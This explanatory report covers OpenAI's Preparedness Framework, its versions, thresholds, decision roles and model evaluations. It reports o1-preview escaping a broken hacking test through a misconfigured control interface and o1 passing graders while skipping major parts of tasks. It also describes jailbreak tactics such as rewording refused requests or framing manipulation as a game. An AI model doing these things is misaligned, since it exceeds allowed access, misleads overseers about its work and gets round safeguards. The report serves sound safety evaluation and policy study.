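# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: its versions, its decisions and who makes them

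## What is the Preparedness Framework?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's written policy for deciding whether one of its AI models is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and whether those safeguards are good enough for the model to be released. It covers only very large harms, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, or cyberattacks automated on a scale that human attackers could not manage. OpenAI has published two versions. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (the 2023 framework) is dated 18 December 2023, and *Preparedness Framework* (the 2025 framework) replaced it on 15 April 2025.

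The policy is about frontier models. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the post that announced the work, used the term for models more capable than the most advanced ones then in existence. People in the field mostly use it more loosely, for the best models of the day. The 2025 framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to offer outside the company. It also covers AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that only OpenAI's own staff use, if they are a substantial step up in capability, and changes to an existing model that would make the old test results misleading. One such change is publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A small update normally needs no new round of safeguards unless the model is unexpectedly more capable.

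### How much harm counts

The rest of the policy depends on how severe an outcome must be for it to apply. In 2023 OpenAI used the term "catastrophic risk", which it defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". This included existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In 2025 OpenAI changed the term to "severe harm", which it defined as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

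The 2025 version kept the same sum of money but gave a rough number for the human toll. This is clearer than "many individuals", which could have meant forty people or forty thousand. However, an attack that killed three hundred people would not count as a severe harm unless it also did enormous economic damage. OpenAI acknowledged in the same footnote that it had set the bar high on purpose, so that the worst risks get attention in proportion, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. The bar is far higher than the one in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law. The threshold there is a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

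Both of OpenAI's definitions describe how large a harm would be, but not how likely it is. A one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic and a one-in-ten chance are the same kind of risk under either definition, so OpenAI has to weigh the difference later, when it judges the safeguards.

### From threat model to public report

The policy sets up a chain of steps, and biological weapons make a convenient example to follow along it.

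OpenAI starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how, and what an AI system would add. One example is a would-be terrorist with some basic technical training who wants to make a known pathogen or poison but doesn't know how. Textbooks and search engines give such a person limited help. The worry is that a model could help a good deal more, as a patient expert adviser would, by explaining why the last laboratory step failed.

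OpenAI uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become serious. The 2025 framework has two levels, High for a model that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical for one that opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so OpenAI is comparing each new model with a world without such assistants, and a model can reach High even if it is only slightly more helpful than last year's. A model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent.

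Testing these thresholds directly would mean letting volunteers try to build a weapon, so OpenAI relies on capability evaluations. These are controlled tests of a model on tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. In biology, they have covered five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release, with questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Most of the tests are automated, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can commission slower work, including laboratory studies and red-teaming, in which people (or, increasingly, other AI models) play the attacker and look for the most harmful things they can get a system to do.

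For these tests, OpenAI commits to using a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. The public will never receive this version; the aim is to find out what a determined attacker could extract if the protections failed. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

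Test scores alone do not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A low score can help to rule this out, but a high score does not prove it, as OpenAI notes in the Frontier Governance Framework. A model that answers exam questions about virology may still be of little use to someone in a badly equipped laboratory. OpenAI's staff have to judge the evidence as a whole. The company has sometimes made a "precautionary designation", which means treating a model as over a threshold without direct proof because it could not rule that out.

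Once a model crosses a threshold, the framework requires safeguards, which are measures to prevent the model's abilities from causing harm. OpenAI can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run software that monitors conversations and blocks suspicious ones, ban accounts, or limit the strongest abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. Security measures protect the weights from thieves, who could otherwise run the model without restrictions. Other safeguards protect against harmful actions the model might take that nobody asked for. At High, safeguards against misuse must be in place before release, and security measures must be in place during development. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

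The standard attack on a refusal is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or disguising a request so that the model does what its makers trained it to decline. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the model GPT-6 Astra, gives results from a set of jailbreak tests concerning cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also puts separate detection software around the model rather than relying on refusals alone.

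The people who decide whether to release a model receive two internal documents. The Capabilities Report describes what the model can do, and the Safeguards Report presents the argument that its protections are sufficient. After the decision, around the time of release, OpenAI publishes a system card, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would continue to publish its findings with each frontier model. Under the 2025 framework, the published information should include the scope of the tests, the results in each area, the reasons for the decision to release and, if the model is beyond High, the safeguards. OpenAI may redact or summarize this information, and it did not promise to publish the two internal reports.

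### Who takes part

Across its versions, the policy gives roles to four bodies. The Preparedness team does research, runs tests and makes forecasts. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. The board of directors oversees those decisions and may reverse them. Since 2025, it has overseen them through its Safety and Security Committee.

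The 2025 framework assigns no duties to the Preparedness team by name. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

The 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case that shows how the four work together. The Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting a model. Using it, the team forecasts that cybersecurity risk will reach "critical" within six months, once a new model finishes training, and asks for the case to be handled urgently. The SAG accepts the evidence and the chief executive agrees. OpenAI must then stop training that model until protections bring the remaining risk down to "high" or below, and must tighten its security against theft. The board does not overrule the decision. The team keeps testing every month, and an outside auditor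 confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

This example is helpful, but everyone in it agrees, as they do in the other example OpenAI gave. A policy like this matters most when the advisers want to wait and the chief executive wants to launch. In that situation, both versions let Leadership decide, and only the board can reverse the decision.

### Timeline

- **26 October 2023.** In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI says that it is creating a team called Preparedness to identify, track and prepare for risks from frontier models. Aleksander Madry leads it. OpenAI also gives the team the job of writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", with tests, a range of protective actions and a structure for oversight.
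- **18 December 2023.** OpenAI publishes a policy with those parts under the name Preparedness Framework (Beta). It gives each model a risk score before and after safety measures in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy.
- **15 April 2025.** OpenAI publishes version 2, with the High and Critical thresholds described above. The areas that it now measures for every covered release, its Tracked Categories, are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
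- **28 May 2026.** OpenAI publishes the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.
- **1 September 2026.** OpenAI gives a model a Critical rating for the first time. The model is Astra and the area is cybersecurity: with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

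On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model on 3 September, two days after the formal rating. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, summarized the tests and referred readers to the full system card.

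### A policy that OpenAI can change

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework and can change it. Both versions call it a "living document", and the 2025 version requires OpenAI to review it at least once a year. As with decisions about models, the SAG recommends changes, Leadership decides whether to make them, and the board may intervene. The chief executive or a delegate therefore decides both what the rules for release are and whether a model meets them, subject only to the board.

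It makes sense to keep such a policy easy to amend, because OpenAI itself called its risk levels "speculative" in 2023, when nobody had yet seen a model that came near the upper ones. But the company can also loosen a rule when it becomes inconvenient, so a promise in one version lasts only if OpenAI is willing to repeat it in the next.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and that it would revise the framework again to bring together its safeguards for training and for release. It published a general account of those safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a third version of the framework.

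## How did the 2023 scorecard work, and how did the first models score?

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model on a scorecard, a table with a row for each area of danger and two columns for the risk before and after safety measures. The ratings determined whether OpenAI could release the model or go on developing it, and how tightly it had to guard the weights. OpenAI stopped using the scorecard in April 2025. The 2025 framework still uses the terms High and Critical, but OpenAI redefined them, so ratings from the two periods are not directly comparable.

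### Four categories and four levels

The cybersecurity category covered the use of a model to break into computer systems or disrupt them. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats covered help with making such weapons. Persuasion covered convincing people to change their beliefs or to act on them. Model autonomy covered what a model could do by itself, including copying itself, acquiring money or computing power, and doing AI research. The sample scorecard in the framework also had a row for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had listed yet and that the Preparedness team was supposed to look for.

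Each category had four levels. For CBRN, OpenAI defined them as follows:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful for making a weapon as what textbooks and search engines already offer. |
| Medium | Give experts in a related advanced field meaningfully better help with creating a known threat, for example unwritten laboratory know-how, details of suppliers or plans for distribution. |
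| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or give meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology. |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous kind of threat, or give anyone at all meaningfully better help with creating a known one, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the whole process of making a weapon without a human. |

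As the risk level on this scale rises, the people the model can help need less training, and the weapons become newer and deadlier. OpenAI considered the risk at Medium limited because the experts the model could help already know a great deal and have reputations. At Critical, it had in mind agents that could kill millions of people.

The other categories covered a similar range, from modest abilities to extreme ones. At the Critical level of persuasion, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In cybersecurity, it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects without human involvement, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. In autonomy, it could survive and copy itself on the open internet with minimal instruction, get past OpenAI's security and escape, or do AI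 research entirely by itself.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document but thought that the Critical thresholds and the High threshold for autonomy were too high. The autonomy row shows why someone might worry, since once a model can escape from the company's computers, it may be too late to find out that training should have stopped. OpenAI partly addressed this by applying its rules to forecasts too, so that it would prepare before a model reached the level, but this depends on the forecasts being accurate.

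To rate a model, the Preparedness team ran tests it called indicators and linked particular results to particular levels. When a model reached or approached one of these results, the SAG examined the data more closely and decided whether the model had reached that level. The highest rating in any category became the model's overall rating. OpenAI promised to test continually, including whenever it more than doubled "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware.

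Very little of this system was visible in December 2023. The sample scorecard described tests in some detail but had the letter X in place of percentages. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that OpenAI said it was adopting the framework that day, even though the tests were only illustrative and the real scorecard did not yet exist.

### What the ratings allowed

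OpenAI attached three rules, which it called safety baselines, to the ratings. If a model reached High before mitigations in any category, or if OpenAI expected it to, the company had to harden its security to prevent theft of the model. It could deploy a model only if the post-mitigation score was Medium or below. It could develop a model further only if that score was High or below, except for work that made the model safer.

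The security rule used the pre-mitigation score because safeguards do little once someone has stolen the weights. The deployment and development rules used the post-mitigation score, so a model that was High without its safeguards could still be deployed if they brought it down to Medium. If they did not, OpenAI could not deploy the model but could continue to train it. For a model that scored Critical before mitigations, OpenAI also required dependable evidence that it would not begin a Critical-risk task unless explicitly told to.

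OpenAI worked through an example in which a newly trained model scores High on persuasion. A High score meant the model was about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election. A Medium score meant it was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper.

In the scenario, the Preparedness team includes the High score in its monthly report, along with the evidence. The chair of the SAG accepts the score, which triggers the rules on security and deployment. OpenAI has to hold the model back until safeguards reduce the risk to Medium, and protect the weights from the groups most likely to want them, which here would probably include foreign disinformation groups. The team consults colleagues and draws up safeguards, the SAG agrees to them, Leadership approves them and the board does not object.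 For the rest of the model's development, the team tests it with and without the safeguards, and finds that it scores Medium with them but still scores High without them. An outside auditor confirms the result and OpenAI releases the model.

The scenario does not specify which safeguards would achieve this, and good ones are hard to think of for persuasion. A model that can write a moving wedding speech and a clear essay can also write propaganda. OpenAI could train it to refuse political requests, but a user can ask for the same text without calling it political.

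### Which models scored Medium

OpenAI published ratings in the system cards for its models. No model in the table below scored above Medium, so the rule against deploying a High model did not block any of these releases.

| Model | Date of system card | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
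| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

GPT-4o was a general model that could handle speech and images. The others were reasoning models, a new line that OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In early 2025, OpenAI also released GPT-4.5 and deep research, an online research tool, under the 2023 framework. The *GPT-4.5 system card* reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models.

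#### Persuasion

GPT-4o only just reached Medium for persuasion. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes experiments in which people read the model's articles on political topics or discussed such topics with it as a chatbot. OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals, but it beat them in three of twelve instances, which was enough for Medium under the thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance. Its voice scored Low. In a survey of over 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race, the model's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and its spoken conversations shifted it 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects of both were close to zero.

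OpenAI tested how persuasive its reasoning models were using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. It had its models reply to old posts, then collected 3,000 ratings from human judges, who scored these replies and persuasive human ones from 1 to 5. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, which covers o1-preview and o1-mini, gives the chance that a random reply from the model would get a better rating than a random human reply. This was 82% for the safeguarded o1-preview, 78% for GPT-4o and 50% for the much older GPT-3.5. OpenAI put o1 and o3-mini at roughly 80% to 90%, and said that clear superhuman performance would require more than 95%.

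These numbers comfortably support a Medium rating, which required only that a model match typical human writing. They are weaker evidence that the models were below High, because a country-wide change agent presumably influences many people over a long time, and one reply to a stranger on Reddit does not test that.

OpenAI also had the models play two games against GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and tries to get a payment out of GPT-4o, which has been told it has $100. In MakeMeSay, the tested model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o noticing the trick. According to the o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), a version of o3-mini without safeguards got a payment in 79% of MakeMePay conversations and won 73% of MakeMeSay games. However, it collected only 9% of the money available, and the victim in both games was another model rather than a person.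 OpenAI labeled both tests "contextual" and kept persuasion at Medium.

#### Weapons

The September 2024 models were the first OpenAI released with a Medium rating for CBRN, as DailyAI noted in *o1 is smarter but more deceptive with a “medium” danger level*. GPT-4o had received a Low a month earlier. OpenAI focused on biology, where it thought the barriers to causing a catastrophe were lowest. It gave the new models the higher rating because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

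The clearest evidence came from a test in which OpenAI showed 44 biologists pairs of answers to long questions about making biological weapons. One answer in each pair came from a model and the other from a human expert with internet access. Without its safety training, o1-preview won 72% of the comparisons on accuracy and 74% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a laboratory. GPT-4o won 52% and 54%, so it was about as good as the experts, and o1-preview was better. In another exercise, six biologists spent a week answering questions of this type with o1-preview's help. All six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, though they also noticed that it invented citations and struggled with the details of very long protocols.

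Other tests showed less improvement. On 108 multiple-choice questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, the version of o1-preview without safeguards got 75% right and GPT-4o got 57%. But both scored 39% on planning DNA cloning, and o1-preview was only about two points ahead on obscure practical knowledge. The models also could not reliably operate biological software or order DNA online. OpenAI argued that the models could not enable a non-expert to make a weapon, because that takes hands-on skills which a chatbot cannot replace. The Medium rating was therefore largely a judgment about the models' advice to experts, which is also how the framework defined Medium.

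The full o1 had similar results in December. OpenAI (2024) reported that o1 without safeguards beat the expert answers 75% of the time on accuracy and 80% on ease of execution. But on a harder version of the faulty-procedures test, where the model had to write its own answer, every model OpenAI tested did worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. OpenAI also hired specialists from Signature Science, a company that works on national security and the life sciences, to test whether o1 could help design new chemical or biological weapons. They rated 22 of their 34 scenarios Medium, 12 Low and none High. o1 summarized published work on such weapons well, but it added little to existing resources when the specialists wanted a design that was both new and feasible.

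The results for o3-mini again supported a Medium rating. It outperformed o1 in the comparison with experts' answers but scored 53% on a virology test, below o1's 59%.

#### Autonomy

OpenAI said o3-mini was its first model to reach Medium in autonomy, and attributed the rating mainly to its performance on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix a described fault in a real software project. The model solved 61% of the problems. The framework's definition of Medium included the ability to carry out well-specified coding tasks with ordinary software and simple supporting tools.

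But o3-mini got that score with tools that OpenAI had built for editing and debugging files. With Agentless, a publicly available set of supporting software, it solved only 39%, while o1 solved 48%. If OpenAI had used only Agentless, o3-mini would have looked weaker than o1, which OpenAI had already rated Low. Most of the 22-point difference between o3-mini's two scores presumably came from the tools, although OpenAI used a slightly earlier version of the model for the better result.

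High, which was much further off, required a model to do open-ended machine learning work that would be a significant step toward improving itself. OpenAI tested for this by asking models to reproduce changes its engineers had made to its code, and o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that the model was confused about how to use its tools, since it kept calling one that did not exist. If that is right, the score is weak evidence of whether o3-mini could have done the research.

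GPT-4o and o1 had stayed at Low. In 100 attempts, GPT-4o never completed the full tasks that OpenAI used to test whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources. o1 sometimes appeared to complete one of these tasks and passed the automatic grader, but people who read those attempts found that it had left out major parts of the work. In some attempts, it had set up an easier model than the one OpenAI had asked for.

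#### Cybersecurity

No model in the table got beyond Low in this category, even as the scores rose. OpenAI used capture-the-flag problems, which are hacking-contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o solved 1% of the professional-level problems, the final o1-preview 7%, o1 13% and o3-mini 21%, although OpenAI changed the test somewhat during this period. A Medium rating meant that a model made human attackers markedly more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. The test didn't measure that directly because the model worked alone, so OpenAI had to judge how the scores related to human attackers' productivity.

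In one of these contests, a version of o1-preview without safeguards was supposed to attack a system that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration error let it reach the control interface of the software running the contest. It briefly tried to repair the broken system, then started a new copy with an added command that printed the hidden text. OpenAI had not planned for this. It called the behavior benign and close to what a system administrator might do, but also said that the episode reflected elements of "power seeking", since the model had gained access to more resources when it could not reach its goal in the intended way. o1-preview was still rated Low in both cybersecurity and autonomy. This is consistent with the definitions, under which a single clever workaround was not enough for Medium.

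### How much a low score proved

All these ratings depended on how hard OpenAI had tried to bring out a model's abilities, and OpenAI said in its cards for o1 and o3-mini that the results were only a lower bound on what the models could do. The research nonprofit METR, which tested several of the models for OpenAI, had the same difficulty. It found o1-preview no better at long autonomous tasks than the best model then available to the public, but could not confidently say how much more it might do with better supporting software. For an early version of o1, METR thought that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model used its tools incorrectly.

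Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, went further and argued that OpenAI had largely not tested the o1 it released, and that o1's scores were too poor to take seriously. OpenAI had run its Preparedness tests on a nearly finished version. It said that the later changes were small improvements to the same underlying model, mostly in following instructions and formats, and that the earlier results still applied.

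I find it hard to dismiss the complaint about the scores, because o1 often did worse than its own preview.

It solved 13% of college-level hacking problems, while o1-preview solved 25% under the same updated method. In a set of machine learning competitions, with ten attempts at each, its rate of winning at least a bronze medal was 13 percentage points lower than o1-preview's. OpenAI attributed the hacking gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. If that is right, the test partly measured instruction-following instead of hacking skill.

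### Why the post-mitigation score was a weak measure

For o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o3-mini, the SAG gave every category the same rating after mitigations as before, "to err on the side of caution". For GPT-4o, OpenAI published the rating from before mitigations. Because these models were rated at most Medium even without safeguards, OpenAI could release them however well the safeguards worked.

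Within the CBRN category, however, the safeguards did affect one judgment about o1, its rating for radiological and nuclear weapons. Nine specialists held 42 conversations about these weapons with a version of o1 without safety training, and rated ten of the conversations Medium and the rest Low. OpenAI then gave the prompts from the more worrying conversations to the safeguarded model, which refused them all, and OpenAI designated o1 Low for these weapons. OpenAI cautioned that it had used no classified information and so could not assess some of the steps involved.

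This reasoning is flawed because the specialists had written their prompts for a model that did not refuse. They had no need to disguise a request, split it into innocent-looking parts or try again in different words. A real attacker would do all three. o1 refused those particular prompts, but it probably still contained the knowledge behind the ten Medium conversations.

The framework made this mistake easy because it required OpenAI to run the same tests on the model before and after adding safeguards. A capability test is meant to measure the best a model can do, but a refusal lowers the score just as a lost ability would.

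The two persuasion games illustrate this. In MakeMePay, where the instructions openly tell the model to be a con artist, safeguards cut o1-preview's success rate from 26% to 12%, and OpenAI attributed such drops mainly to refusals. In MakeMeSay, where the model has to manipulate its opponent but the instructions describe a game, the success rate was 50% without safeguards and 49% with them. OpenAI noted that asking a model to play a game does not break any of its rules. Describing manipulation as a game would therefore have helped a user avoid refusals.

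Some scores were higher with safeguards than without them. On ChangeMyView, o1-preview scored 76% without safeguards and 82% with them. The two versions had gone through different training after the initial stage, and the difference in their scores reflected all of that training, not just the safety training, so it doesn't show that the safeguards made the model more dangerous.

OpenAI had direct evidence that its models often answered reworded versions of requests they had first refused. In red-teaming for the September models, testers took requests that a model had refused and used automated methods to rewrite them to try to get an answer. o1-preview resisted these attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini 15% of the time. The requests came from many areas, not only weapons, so the figures do not measure the chance of extracting a dangerous recipe.

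The 2023 framework also called for OpenAI to look for the "worst known case" with safeguards on, so a tester who took this seriously would have attacked the model's refusals before assigning a score. But the method worked poorly for safeguards outside the model. For example, the framework suggested limiting a dangerous model to trusted users, which could reduce the risk a great deal without changing any of the model's answers on a capability test. OpenAI's *deep research system card* describes another such safeguard. OpenAI prevented the tool from opening web addresses it had made up itself, so that an attacker couldn't trick it into leaking private data. Testers would have to attack the whole system to evaluate this barrier, because a test of the model's knowledge or skill would miss it.

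Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI judges a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the scorecard became the Capabilities Report, and the case for the safeguards went into the Safeguards Report. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* states that these two reasoning models were the first OpenAI launched under the new version.

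## What did the April 2025 revision change in the thresholds and tests?

In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its four risk levels to two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and stopped scoring each model a second time with its safeguards on. Safeguards therefore no longer lower a model's rating. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 with a rating of High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have released Astra until it judged that safeguards had brought both scores down to Medium.

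In some ways this changed less than it seems to, because the "risk levels" of 2023 already described what a model could do, and OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if the safeguards were good enough. But OpenAI no longer has to express a safeguard's effect as a loss of ability. In its change log, OpenAI accepts that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, and calls the old method of rerunning the tests on the safeguarded model "flawed".

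The revision removed a fixed target for safeguards. Medium previously had a written definition in every category, so an outsider could at least ask whether a safeguarded model met it. The 2025 framework instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post comparing the two versions, objects that this phrase would fit any dangerous capability and does not specify how sure OpenAI must be. The post still favors the new structure over the old post-mitigation scores.

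### Old and new thresholds compared

In the table, "tighter" means a less capable model can now cross the threshold, and "looser" means a model must be more capable than before to cross it. An exploit is a working method of breaking into a system through a software flaw, and a hardened system has extra protection against such break-ins.

| Threshold | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
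| Biology, High | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or helps anyone with basic training to make a threat | Helps a novice with a basic technical background to make a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Looser for experts, tighter for novices |
| Biology, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or helps anyone at all to make a known one, or completes the whole process without a human | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process for a biological threat without a human | Looser |
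| Cybersecurity, High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets by itself, or carries out a whole operation by itself from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" flaws | Mostly tighter |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects by itself, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general goal | The same, except that "all software projects" became "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |

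#### Biology

The revision loosened the thresholds most for models that help experts. In 2023, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop any new kind of threat, even a weak one. OpenAI explained that a weak new threat was an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defenses would be poor or nonexistent. Now a new threat made by an expert counts only at Critical, and only if it is "highly dangerous". OpenAI's example is a new agent comparable to the worst known biological weapons. A model that helped a virologist design a moderately dangerous new pathogen would not cross either threshold on that ground, though it might well be High anyway if it could also help novices.

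For novices, the fixed comparison with 2021 makes the test stricter, because the 2023 definition of High gave no date and the tools used for comparison kept improving. The new definition is still vague about how many novices must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean 0.01% or all of them.

The Critical threshold no longer covers a model that helps "anyone" make a known threat. A model that could guide a person with no training through making a known pathogen would now be High. OpenAI would need safeguards before releasing it but could continue developing it. At Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The change follows from the new general definition of Critical, which requires a new kind of route to severe harm. It still loosens the framework, because a known pathogen can be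 very deadly and the danger grows with the number of people who can make it.

The revision also narrowed the full automation case, which used to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear threats as well as biological ones. A model connected to laboratory equipment that could make a nerve agent with no human help would no longer be Critical for that reason alone.

#### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, by contrast, most of the changes lower the threshold. The 2023 example of a high-value exploit was one that takes over an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything, and OpenAI expressly left out weaker flaws that attackers could already buy cheaply. The 2025 version refers to "operationally relevant" flaws and "reasonably hardened" targets, which is a lower bar, although the framework defines neither term. But a model must now remove a bottleneck to attacking at scale, so a single impressive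 exploit produced at great expense, which might have met the 2023 threshold, might not meet the new one.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a different worry about the High threshold, that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. The 2023 framework covered this case by rating a model Medium if it more than halved the time attackers needed for key tasks. The 2025 wording gives automation only as an example of how a model might remove a bottleneck, so OpenAI could rate such a model High but is not required to.

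The change at Critical probably mattered for Astra. Under the old wording, a model could be Critical if it could break into "all software projects". Nobody could realistically show that, because a single project that resisted the model would be a counterexample. Astra fell well short of this standard when Irregular, a security company, tested it before release on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved 86 of them but none of the seven hardest, and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra could therefore have been Critical under the old wording only by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal.

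That other route to Critical is worded the same in both versions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described most of the framework as dating back to 2023, which is fair for this part but not for the biology thresholds.

### How OpenAI tests a release

The 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. Letting customers retrain an existing model can therefore bring it back into scope. When forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before it is finished, OpenAI must choose a suitable intermediate version to test. The SAG decides doubtful cases.

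This scope is wide, but OpenAI has to decide what is plausible before it runs the tests. The 2023 framework also tied testing to growth in the computing power used to train a model. By 2025, advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models without major new training runs, and it wanted tests that could keep up with more frequent releases.

Every covered model therefore goes through the automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. The score it fixes in advance for each one is the "indicative threshold". For High in biology, OpenAI gave Astra four of these tests:

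| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Obscure practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36% | 48% | 63% |

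OpenAI set the threshold for the practical knowledge test at the score experts would get if their most common answer to each question were counted. The other three thresholds are roughly what a scientist at the 80th percentile scored. Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, but said further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. OpenAI also suspected that two of the tests Astra passed were nearly saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the scores are no longer very informative.

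On the practical knowledge test, Astra declined so many questions that its raw score was below the threshold, and it crossed the threshold only because OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This errs on the side of caution, but the framework calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, which would have shown what Astra knew. Counting refusals as correct also makes models harder to compare, because a model can gain points by becoming more reluctant to answer. For this reason, OpenAI attributed the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training.

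All four are written tests, so they don't show whether a novice could follow the model's advice in a laboratory. OpenAI uses them because it thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the kind people learn by doing and rarely write down.

#### Tests for Critical in biology

Setting thresholds for Critical is harder. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new and based on unpublished laboratory results. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through versions of a receptor protein from 35 mammals. Astra's best result was 0.45 on a combined scale, below the indicative threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called its approach preliminary. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, so OpenAI concluded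 that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

The evidence is fairly reassuring about the skills OpenAI tested, since Astra was far from the threshold on three of the four tests. It was closer on the fourth, predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, where it scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI also lists creative ideation as an obstacle to making a new pathogen, and none of the four tests measures that directly.

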